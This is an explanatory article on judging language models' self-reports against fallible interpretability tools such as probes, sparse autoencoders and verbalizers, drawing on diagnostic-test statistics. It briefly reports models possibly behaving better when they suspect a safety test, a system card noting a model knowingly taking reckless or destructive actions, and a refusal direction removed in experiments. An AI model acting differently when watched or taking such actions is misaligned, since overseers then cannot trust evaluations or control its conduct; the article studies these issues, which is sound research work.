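# Checking a language model's self-reports against interpretability tools that can themselves be wrong

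## What is a self-report checked against, and why can the check be wrong?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text by computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and users can ask them why they refused a request, how sure they are, or whether they suspected a test. The answer is a self-report, a statement a model makes about its own internal state or about how it reached an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that anyone can get a self-report by typing a follow-up question, without special tools or access to the model's internals.

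Self-reports also tend to sound right whether or not they are. Developers train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to give answers that people find helpful. Neither step directly rewards an accurate account of the model's own computation, and the training text is full of people explaining how they think. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model has little reason to connect the word "I" with its own workings, because most sentences containing that word in its training text refer to somebody else. The model can therefore confabulate, which means giving a plausible account that was not produced by the state or process it describes, though the account may still happen to be true.

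Psychologists faced the same problem with people half a century ago. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause it rather than a memory of making it. As support, they noted that people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences that its participants reported. On this view, a report is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. The evidence has weaknesses, several of which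 Nisbett and Wilson listed themselves. Some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. The experimenters had also deliberately picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, yet they predicted the real influences no better than the participants reported them. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no research programme that continued its work.

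In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe asking Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 in late 2024 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under the last it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". It could not read aloud, and this version did not work through a draft before answering. Some of the other steps can be read more charitably. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to some elephant-related activity inside the network, but Comșa and Shanahan found it far more plausible that the model was imitating the way human writers talk about writing.

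Their other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. A model cannot read this setting. Comșa and Shanahan had an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered HIGH. More direct questions often failed, and they did not try to measure how often the method works. They still count the successes as a minimal form of introspection, because they define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the setting affects the style of the sentence, and the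 style leads to the answer.

Others want more than a causal link between state and report, because in this case the link runs through text that any reader could judge as well. Song and colleagues, as summarised by Barez and colleagues, found that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets stricter conditions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), including that the state must influence the report internally, without passing through the model's output. A temperature report based on the model's output fails that condition. Lindsey also separates accuracy from grounding, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because its training taught it the phrase.

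One claim in the elephant report was recognizably false because the model could not have read anything aloud. The report's other claims would look the same whether they were true or false. Experimenters could check what a model said about its temperature because they had chosen the setting themselves. Nobody chooses whether a model suspects a test, or which consideration leads it to refuse, so for questions like these researchers have turned to the model's internals. Sometimes the report and the internals clearly differ. Scientific American reported that Claude's textbook account of how it solved an equation did not match its inner workings.

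### What there is to look at

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The river bank was*, for example, might become four tokens, one per word. At each token's position, the model starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token without its context. The starting vector at *bank* is therefore the same whether the text is about rivers or money.

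The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at *bank* can take up something from *river*. The other part, called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to what is already there. In simplified notation:

*h*(new) = *h*(old) + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

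The running vector *h* is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position. If the model has 40 layers, these four words yield 160 residual-stream activations, one for each layer and position. The final layer's activation at *was* determines the probabilities for the next word, which might be *muddy*.

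Researchers can record all of these numbers exactly, but working out what they mean is harder. If the model has identified this bank as the edge of a river, that information is somewhere in the activations, but usually no single number represents it. Barez and colleagues describe how individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore need tools to find directions, which are patterns across the whole vector.

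A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The researcher chooses the property beforehand, such as whether an activation carries information about water. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is for the more open question of what an activation contains. It is a network that rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

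*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, or feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given activation. Features don't come with names, so another language model usually reads passages in which a feature is strong and proposes a short label.

An **attribution graph** maps which features contributed to one particular output and how those features influenced one another. Researchers compute it on a substitute for part of the model that uses features to imitate the original.

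A **verbalizer** is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one kind, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. Activation oracles, a related kind, answer a researcher's questions about an activation (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

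Researchers can follow up any of these readings with an intervention, in which they change an activation or an input and measure the effect on the output. If a model reports that a piece of information decided its answer, replacing that information should change the answer. Barez and colleagues put this first among their checks on self-reports, ahead of comparison with other interpretability tools.

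### Two unknowns and one observation

A self-report's reference is the measurement it is scored against. Interpretability tools are imperfect references because they make errors, so the reference is in doubt as well as the self-report. Suppose the question is whether a model suspected it was being tested during some task, and the self-report and the tool's output are each either yes or no.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
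|---|---|---|
| **Report right** | They match | They differ |
| **Report wrong** | They differ | They match |

A researcher would have to know the truth to say which cell a case belongs in, but one who needs the tool can see only whether the self-report matches the tool's answer. A match may mean that both are right or that both are wrong, and a mismatch does not show which one to correct.

Collecting more cases does not by itself reveal whether the model's reports or the tool are more accurate. If the reports are right 90 percent of the time, the tool is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they match in 66 percent of cases (63 percent where both are right and 3 percent where both are wrong). If the two accuracy figures are swapped, they still match in 66 percent of cases. The tool is wrong in 27 of every 34 mismatches in the first situation, and the report is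 wrong in 27 of every 34 in the second. A researcher who treats the tool as the truth would give the model a score of 66 percent in both situations.

The table also simplifies most real comparisons by assuming that the report and the tool answer the same yes-or-no question. A model may be describing its answer as a whole while a probe reads one layer at one token, so the two can differ even when both are right. When more than two answers are possible, the report and the tool can also both be wrong and still disagree.

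*Don't Ask* (2026) asked models to rate their own emotional states with a number and compared the ratings with probes for those states. The ratings changed as expected when the researchers pushed activations along emotional directions, so they had some connection to the models' internal states. But they were less specific than the probes, which picked up different information about different states. The paper acknowledges that its probes may not capture exactly the intended states. It still attributes the mismatch to the ratings, because the probes could consistently be used to read and change behaviour associated with each state. It also suggests that the rating question itself disturbs the state it asks about. Attributing the mismatch to the ratings seems reasonable, but only because of the behavioural evidence, since bad probes could explain the mismatch equally well.

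### How the tools go wrong

Three weaknesses recur across these interpretability tools, in different combinations. One is reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder closely approximates an activation as a sum of features, but anyone who looks only at the features will miss whatever the sum leaves out. If a model correctly reports a state that lies in the omitted part, the report will look unsupported. Attribution graphs built from such features have the same problem, and a natural language autoencoder has a similar one, since a paragraph of English cannot carry every detail of a long vector.

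A tool can also find something real and miss the rest. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may identify one pathway that contributes to a behaviour but miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway would have been enough alone. They give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other structures may also matter. So when a model mentions a reason that no tool has found, the model may have invented it, or the search may have been too narrow.

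Ambiguous labels are the third weakness, and perhaps the easiest to overlook, because labels are what people read. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to lying, to stories about lying, or to the word itself. Researchers usually test a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) identifies labelling as the stage where the process becomes less reliable. Probes have a similar problem, since one trained on examples of fear and calm may detect some other difference between the two sets. Verbalizers skip the separate labelling step, but their sentences still need interpreting and can be false. Some of what a model computes may also have no good name in any human language, so any label for it would be approximate.

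### Where this matters

Developers already use both kinds of evidence when they assess models for release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, lists both self-reports and emotion probes among its methods for assessing the model's welfare. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 cites interpretability analyses as indicating that the model is aware, while taking certain reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive. The card also describes the model as unusually sceptical of its self-reports, which it repeatedly asked Anthropic to verify.

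Errors matter more in safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned suspecting a test, but the verbalizer's descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 percent of the time. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be wrong, and says it looks for recurring themes and tries to corroborate them with independent methods. Claude's silence is also weak evidence, because not mentioning a suspicion is different from denying one. Some of Claude's good behaviour may have depended on suspecting a test if the descriptions are right, but a researcher who trusts them when they are wrong will discount sound results.

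## When a report and a tool disagree, which one is wrong?

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it suspected it was being tested during a task. The model says no, but a verbalizer's description of its activations mentions suspicion. The model may have been lying or mistaken, but there are several other possible explanations, and each has a different remedy.

Sometimes the report is wrong. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested phi-4, a Microsoft language model, with real interventions in some trials and sham interventions in others, and asked it whether anything had changed. The researchers knew which interventions were real, so they could check its answers. phi-4 reported no change in all 94 real trials and all 96 sham trials that produced a usable answer. A tool that detected the interventions would have correctly contradicted phi-4 in all 94 real trials.

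The tool can also be wrong, either because it detects something that isn't there or because it mislabels something real. Suppose a feature labelled "suspects a test" responds to any mention of exams. When a user asks for help studying for an exam, the feature will contradict the model's honest report that it doesn't suspect a test, an error that a better label would fix.

The report and the tool may also both be right, because they can describe different layers, moments or levels of detail. *Don't Ask* compared models' ratings of their own emotional states with probe scores. Over ten-turn conversations, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average while the models' ratings rose. The researchers read the probes both before asking for a rating and at the start of the model's answer. Where rating and probe were significantly related, the earlier reading explained 2.0 percent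 of the variation in the ratings and the later one 13.6 percent. Asking for a rating typically shifted the probe score by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the previous reply. A rating may therefore reflect the model's state after the question more than its state before it. Timing probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since even the later reading left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

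Researchers who compare two medical tests face a similar problem. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) recommends giving both tests within a short time, because a patient's condition may change in between. The problem is worse with language models because the question itself can cause the change.

A report and a tool can also differ in their level of detail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that people may accurately describe what they considered and still be mistaken about why they reached their conclusion. If a model reports noticing odd file names, and an intervention shows that those names had no effect on its decision, both can be true.

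The question may have no definite answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects a model's behaviour can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might classify a film review as negative because it contains both *dreadful* and *unwatchable*, either of which would have been enough. An explanation that names only *dreadful* does well if the test keeps that word and deletes the rest, because the verdict stays negative, but badly if the test deletes only that word, because *unwatchable* produces the same verdict. The paper distinguishes such conflicts from measurement error. Asking for an accurate explanation doesn't specify which comparison should count, so "I decided this because of *dreadful*" may be neither true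 nor false until somebody specifies what "because" requires.

All this suggests checking what the report and the tool each measure before asking which one is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the same advice for methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It cites a comparison in which methods widely treated as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5, and argues that many such disagreements are uninformative because the methods compute different quantities.

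### A worked example

In the simplest case, the report and the tool answer the same yes-or-no question, and that question has a correct answer. Medical statisticians describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of present states it detects, and its specificity, the share of absent states it correctly calls absent. phi-4's reports had a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100 percent.

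Suppose that a state is present in 30 percent of cases. The tool has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The report has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, so it misses the state in 40 percent of the cases where it is present and falsely claims it in 5 percent of the cases where it is absent. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each class. When the state is present, the tool is then equally likely to miss it whether or not the report does, and when the state is absent, the tool is equally likely to give a false alarm whether or not the report does.

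Out of 2,000 cases, the state is present in 600 and absent in 1,400. The tool detects the state in 480 of the 600, and the report misses 40 percent of those, which leaves 192 cases where the state is present but only the tool is positive. The tool also gives false positives in 140 of the 1,400. The report is correctly negative in 95 percent of those, which adds 133 cases where only the tool is positive. The other rows are calculated the same way.

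| | State present | State absent | Total | Chance that the state is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both yes** | 288 | 7 | 295 | 98% |
| **Only the tool yes** | 192 | 133 | 325 | 59% |
| **Only the report yes** | 72 | 63 | 135 | 53% |
| **Both no** | 48 | 1,197 | 1,245 | 4% |

The last column is an application of Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of getting this pair of answers with the state present by the total probability of getting them. When only the tool is positive:

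P(present) = (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.096 / 0.1625 ≈ 0.59

When the report and the tool agree, they are nearly always right. When they disagree, the tool is right only slightly more often than the report, in 255 of 460 cases (55 percent). A researcher who always sided with the tool would therefore be wrong 205 times. A disagreement is still informative, because a positive answer from either one raises the chance that the state is present from 30 percent to more than half, even when the other is negative.

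### What happens to the report's score

Many comparisons skip this calculation and score the report as if the tool were always right. Here the tool is positive in 620 cases and the report agrees in 295 of them, an apparent sensitivity of 48 percent. The tool is negative in 1,380 cases and the report agrees in 1,245, an apparent specificity of 90 percent. The true figures are higher, at 60 and 95 percent, because this method counts some of the tool's errors against the model. For example, 133 of the model's apparent misses are correct negative reports where the tool gave a false positive. Even a model whose reports were always correct would appear to have a sensitivity of only 77 percent and a specificity of 91 percent.

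In general, let *p* be the share of cases in which the state is present, *S* and *C* the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and *s* and *c* the report's. Two further quantities describe how far to trust the tool. *V* is the chance that the state is present when the tool is positive, and *W* is the chance that it is absent when the tool is negative:

*V* = *pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*))

*W* = (1 − *p*)*C* / ((1 − *p*)*C* + *p*(1 − *S*))

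If the errors are independent, then:

apparent sensitivity = *V* × *s* + (1 − *V*) × (1 − *c*)

apparent specificity = *W* × *c* + (1 − *W*) × (1 − *s*)

Each apparent figure combines the report's results on cases the tool classified correctly with its results on cases the tool got wrong. If the report is better than chance, the combined figure cannot exceed the true value.

Because *V* and *W* depend on *p*, the score also changes with how common the state is. If the state is present in 5 percent of cases instead of 30, the apparent sensitivity drops from 48 to 21 percent, even though the tool and the report are as accurate as before. A researcher who compares two models this way might conclude that one is worse at reporting the state when the state is just rarer in that model.

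The US FDA has dealt with the same problem in medical testing. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), it tells manufacturers to use the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when they compare a new test with a method that is not a reference standard. By that rule, the 48 percent above measures agreement and does not directly show whether the report is correct. The FDA also discourages dropping unclear results and suggests calculating the figures twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. That advice would matter for the smallest Qwen model in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which gave a scorable report in only about one trial in seven.

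If the tool's own error rates are known, the calculation can run backwards. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested a correction that takes only the observed counts and the reference's sensitivity and specificity. In the worked example the report is positive in 430 cases, and in 135 of them the tool is negative:

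corrected sensitivity = (430 × 0.90 − 135) / (620 − 2,000 × 0.10) = 252 / 420 = 0.60

Correcting for errors in the reference test recovers the true value if the two tests' errors are independent. A cell test for precancerous changes in HIV patients seemed to have a sensitivity of 0.65 when judged against biopsies, but 0.89 after researchers allowed for errors in the biopsies. The correction becomes unstable when nearly everyone or nearly no one has the condition. In one set of simulations with a very rare condition, the average estimated sensitivity was over five trillion, although sensitivity cannot exceed one.

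People who evaluate language models already use a simpler correction of this kind. They often have one model judge whether another's answers are correct, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends adjusting the result for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which statisticians have used since 1978:

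true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The tool in the worked example is positive in 31 percent of cases, so the formula gives an estimated true rate of (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 30 percent. Researchers estimate a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with correct labels on a calibration set. Such labels are easy to get for answers to maths problems, but they usually don't exist for whether a model suspected it was being tested.

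### Why the table cannot settle it

If the error rates are unknown, a researcher has only the four totals (295, 325, 135 and 1,245). They must add up to 2,000, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: how common the state is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) make the same count for two medical tests in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*.

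Because two numbers are missing, very different accounts fit the data equally well. Each row below assumes independent errors and produces the same four totals, apart from rounding in the percentages.

| State present | Tool: sensitivity, specificity | Report: sensitivity, specificity | Disagreements in which the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 100%, 100% | 48%, 90% | 100% |
| 30% | 80%, 90% | 60%, 95% | 55% |
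| 20% | 77%, 81% | 92%, 96% | 17% |
| 21.5% | 69%, 79% | 100%, 100% | 0% |

When a new test agrees poorly with an imperfect one, the FDA says, "There is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation." Scoring a report against a tool assumes, without evidence, that the tool is right. A third measure with independent errors would in principle provide enough data to estimate how often each is wrong, but this extra information has to come from outside the comparison between the report and the tool.

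### Re-examining only the disagreements

Researchers might recheck only the cases where report and tool disagree, perhaps with a slower and better method. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to calculate accuracy.

Its guidance gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 patients and disagree on nine. A perfect third test agrees with the new one in eight of the nine. If the researchers use the third test to settle those nine and leave the other 211 alone, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 98 percent. In fact it detects 44 of 51, or 86 percent. Both tests missed the same six people, and nobody retested them because the tests agreed.

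The same thing happens with the report and the tool. If a perfect method settled all 460 disagreements, and the researcher assumed that the 1,540 agreements were correct, the report's sensitivity would come out at 66 percent and the tool's at 87 percent, against true values of 60 and 80. The report's accuracy is now overstated rather than understated. Deciding each disagreement by a coin toss would raise the report's sensitivity further, to 69 percent on average, because each toss that favours the report turns a disagreement into an agreement, and no agreement can become a disagreement.

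Re-examining some of the agreements as well removes the bias, provided that the better method reveals the truth. The FDA describes a design that checks all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then weights the results to account for the sampling. In the worked example, 48 of the 55 hidden errors are in cases where both answers are no. A study of whether a model suspects it is being tested would therefore have to spend much of its effort on transcripts where neither the model nor the tool gave any sign of suspicion.

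The method used to settle disagreements also has to be independent of the two methods being compared. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviewed four studies that used PCR, a DNA-copying technique, to settle disagreements between conventional methods and a new test also based on PCR. The reviewers expected PCR to favour the new test. It generally did when only the new test was positive, but it more often favoured the conventional methods when only they were positive. A second probe trained on the same examples as the first would be a similarly poor way to settle a disagreement between the first probe and a model's self-report.

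Disagreements are still worth investigating because they may show why a tool or a report fails. In the *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers retested samples with discordant results when enough was left and published what they found, but they left the original performance figures unchanged.

### What the prior does to the verdict

Whether to believe the report or the tool depends heavily on how common the state is. In the worked example, a positive result from the tool and a negative one from the report multiply the odds that the state is present by about 3.4, and the reverse combination multiplies them by about 2.7. If the state is present in 5 percent of cases, its probability rises to only 15 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second. If it is present in 60 percent of cases, the probabilities are 83 and 80 percent. So the positive result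 is probably wrong when the state is rare, and the negative result is probably wrong when it is common, regardless of which measure produced it. Always trusting the tool, or always trusting the model, would fail in both situations.

The error rates can also vary from place to place. *Variation in Specificity of HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests over Place and Time* used a statistical model to divide conflicting HIV results into false positives and false negatives. It attributed 90.1 percent of them to false positives overall, but in India it attributed 38.4 percent to false negatives. The India estimate is based on relatively few conflicting results.

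Bayesian statistics offers a way to fill in unknown error rates with explicit assumptions. Joseph and colleagues studied 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal who had been tested for a parasitic worm. Stool examinations were positive in 24.7 percent and blood tests in 77.2 percent. The researchers asked a panel of specialists for plausible ranges for each test's sensitivity and specificity, then combined these with the data. They estimated that 76 percent were infected, with a 95 percent interval from 52 to 91 percent, and attributed most of the disagreement to stool examinations that missed infections. The specialists had good reason to trust positive stool results, because someone has to see the parasite under a microscope.

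The answer still depended on what the specialists believed. When the researchers widened every range by ten percentage points, the lower end of the interval fell from 52 to 41 percent. The data also barely narrowed the estimate of the blood test's specificity. Treating uncertain error rates as exact made the result look much more precise than it was. With the blood test alone, the interval for the infection rate ran from 23 to 99 percent, but it shrank to between 78 and 99 percent when the researchers assumed a sensitivity of exactly 80 percent and a specificity of exactly 70 percent.

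For language models, researchers can look for this outside information by testing each measure on its own. Barez and colleagues recommend asking a model the same question in different words, since a report that changes with the wording is suspect whatever the tool finds. *Don't Ask* tested its probes in two ways without using the ratings. In the first test, researchers pushed models' activations along each probe's direction, and another model judged which of two replies better expressed the intended state. The judge chose correctly between 63 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the model and the emotion. In the second, they told models to express one extreme or the other, for instance to respond "in the happiest way possible", and the probes scored the replies in the right order on average for every model and emotion.

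These checks may still overestimate the probes' accuracy. The FDA warns that a study restricted to very healthy and very sick people will overestimate a test's accuracy, because it leaves out the difficult cases in between. Replies written to be as happy as possible are also easy cases. In ordinary conversations, the drifts that the probes measured averaged only between a third and two thirds of a standard deviation.

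## How can a sparse autoencoder feature mislead?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a researcher a list of active features, each with a short label, to compare with a model's self-report. The list may omit the state the model reported, and a label may describe its feature incorrectly. These errors have different origins because the features come from training the SAE on the model's activations, while the labels are added afterwards.

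### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* is a learned table of numbers with one row per feature, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The result is the sparse code, *z*, a list of strengths with one entry for each feature in the dictionary, often tens of thousands. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, which has length one, by that feature's strength, then adds up the results and a constant to get the rebuilt activation, *ĥ*.

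Training adjusts both halves over a very large number of activations to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, and *λ* sets its strength. Without the penalty, the network could reconstruct activations very accurately from thousands of overlapping features that nobody could interpret. Some newer SAEs instead limit the number of active features directly, keeping, say, the 50 strongest and setting the rest to zero.

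Researchers usually summarise the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²)

A perfect SAE scores 1. One that always gave the average activation, whatever the text, would score 0.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still completely miss one of the model's internal states. If the model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1 percent of the variance, an SAE that failed to capture it could still explain the other 99 percent.

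The loss also makes an SAE more likely to omit weak states than strong ones. Suppose an activation contains an amount *a* along one feature's direction, and no other feature overlaps with it. Setting that feature's strength to *z* adds (*a* − *z*)² + *λz* to the loss, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − *λ*/2, or at zero if *a* is less than *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, an amount of 3 appears in the code as 2.5, and an amount of 0.4 doesn't appear at all. So if a model accurately reports a faint suspicion, its features may not support the report, even though they would support an accurate report of a strong suspicion. SAEs with a quota of 50 features have a similar problem, because they drop a state that ranks 51st even if it is real.

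An SAE lacks features for some concepts. Its dictionary has a fixed size, and training tends to leave out rare concepts. A feature that reduces the error by 4 on one activation in a million lowers the average error less than one that reduces it by 0.01 on one in a thousand. The concept of suspecting a safety test is probably rare in ordinary training text, so an SAE may have no feature for it. Researchers also often train an SAE on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then apply it to the assistant that developers made from that model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used two of its three SAEs this way. An SAE trained on a base model can't have learned to represent a state that arises only after the model has learned to be an assistant.

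Even when a sparse autoencoder's dictionary includes a concept, it may split that concept across several features. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature for deception might split into separate ones for fraud, bluffing at cards and lies in fiction, and a researcher who watches only one of them will miss the others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Leask and colleagues showing that no set of basic features stays the same across dictionary sizes, so there is no obvious size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary.

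Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose every phishing email in the training text is also deceptive. An SAE could represent such an email with two features at right angles, one for phishing and one for deception. Each would have a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature pointing halfway between them would need a strength of only √2 to give the same reconstruction, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours a phishing feature that includes deception, and the general deception feature stops activating on phishing emails. It still responds to other kinds of deception, so its label looks right. But if a model wrote a phishing email and admitted that it was deceptive, a researcher who checked only the deception feature would find no support for the admission.

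Two training runs on the same activations can also produce different dictionaries. *Case Study*, an unsigned assessment of the evidence for SAE features, reports that separate runs overlap little across most of the dictionary, though the strongest and most frequent features are relatively stable. A feature that appears in one run and not the next may reflect the dictionary more than the model. Training a second SAE and looking for the same feature is an obvious check before using that feature to contradict a self-report.

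### Where labels come from

The language model that labels a feature is usually shown only the passages, from a large collection, that activate the feature most strongly. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-4o mini labelled "references to dishonesty and deception in various contexts". Taken literally, this label describes text about dishonesty, so the feature would probably activate when a model truthfully explains how a fraud works, but might not when a model lies about the weather.

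Researchers commonly score a feature's label by simulation. They give a language model only the label and have it predict how strongly the feature will activate at each word of some new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, so perfect predictions score 1.

A label that names the wrong concept can predict when a feature activates almost as well as the right label would. Suppose a feature responds to the vocabulary of secrecy, such as *hidden* or *cover story*, but is labeled "deception". Out of 1,000 passages, 100 involve deception, 100 use the vocabulary of secrecy, and 95 do both. If the feature is either on or off, the label predicts it correctly in 990 passages, a correlation of 0.94. The label fails on five plainly worded lies and five honest conversations about secrets, which are the cases a researcher would need to get right when checking whether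 a model has lied. Testing more text of the same kind won't show which concept the feature follows; only passages chosen to separate the two can do that. *Case Study* notes that researchers rarely run this test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, suggest that SAEs may be especially prone to producing features that track surface cues instead of the behaviour they seem to represent. Their simplified mathematical analysis shows that pressure towards sparsity can make an SAE keep stable, simple correlates of a behaviour and suppress the more varied activity behind it. For example, reasoning takes many forms, but phrases like "let me check" recur, so a feature that seems to mark reasoning may mark the phrases. They propose trying to disprove such labels by inserting the cue words into other text and by having a language model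 search for counterexamples.

Another way to test a label is to steer, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. If the label is right, more of the feature should produce more of what the label describes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried this on a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. When they amplified the feature, the model began to answer like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at the highest setting it gave no disclaimers. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a similar feature in Gemma 2, where suppressing the feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". The label described where the feature was naturally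 active but didn't predict what steering with it would do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues that found a similar problem with individual neurons, where even high-confidence explanations had little causal accuracy.

### Eleven features with the right labels

Suppose a model reports noticing something odd in its own processing while a feature labelled "self-monitoring" is active. The active feature does not necessarily confirm the report. An open-source project ran causal tests on features like this.

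The project used concept injection, which adds a concept's vector to a model's activations and then tests whether the model detects anything. It ran 1,600 trials on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and recorded the activations of about 262,000 SAE features. Eleven features were much stronger when the model detected an injection than when it missed one. Their labels fell into three groups (self-monitoring, emotional or experiential language, and hedging), roughly what one would expect from a model describing a strange experience.

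The project then tested whether these features caused the reports. In 80 trials with an injected concept and all eleven features removed, the model noticed 75 percent of the injections, compared with 70 percent when the features were left alone. In another 80 trials, no concept was injected, but the eleven features were held at the levels typical of a successful detection. If they caused the reports, false reports should have become more common. Instead they fell from 49 to 35 percent.

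The project's conclusion that the features accompany detection but don't cause it is the most natural reading of the result, but 80 trials could miss a modest effect. The removal also covered only one layer and the last token position, so information could have reached the output through other layers or positions. Other parts of a model can also compensate for a removed one, which is called the Hydra effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that, as a result, even a strong intervention on an active component may barely change the output.

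Gemma reported noticing something in almost half of the trials where nothing had happened, so many of its correct detections may have been luck. If so, the eleven features could reflect how the model talks when it reports that something feels unusual, whether or not anything is.

Something inside a model may still control such reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studied larger open models including Gemma3-27B, describes two interventions that increase introspective reporting. One removes a direction associated with refusal, and the other adds a steering vector trained for the purpose. Neither involves choosing a feature because its label sounds introspective.

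### "Deception" features and claims of experience

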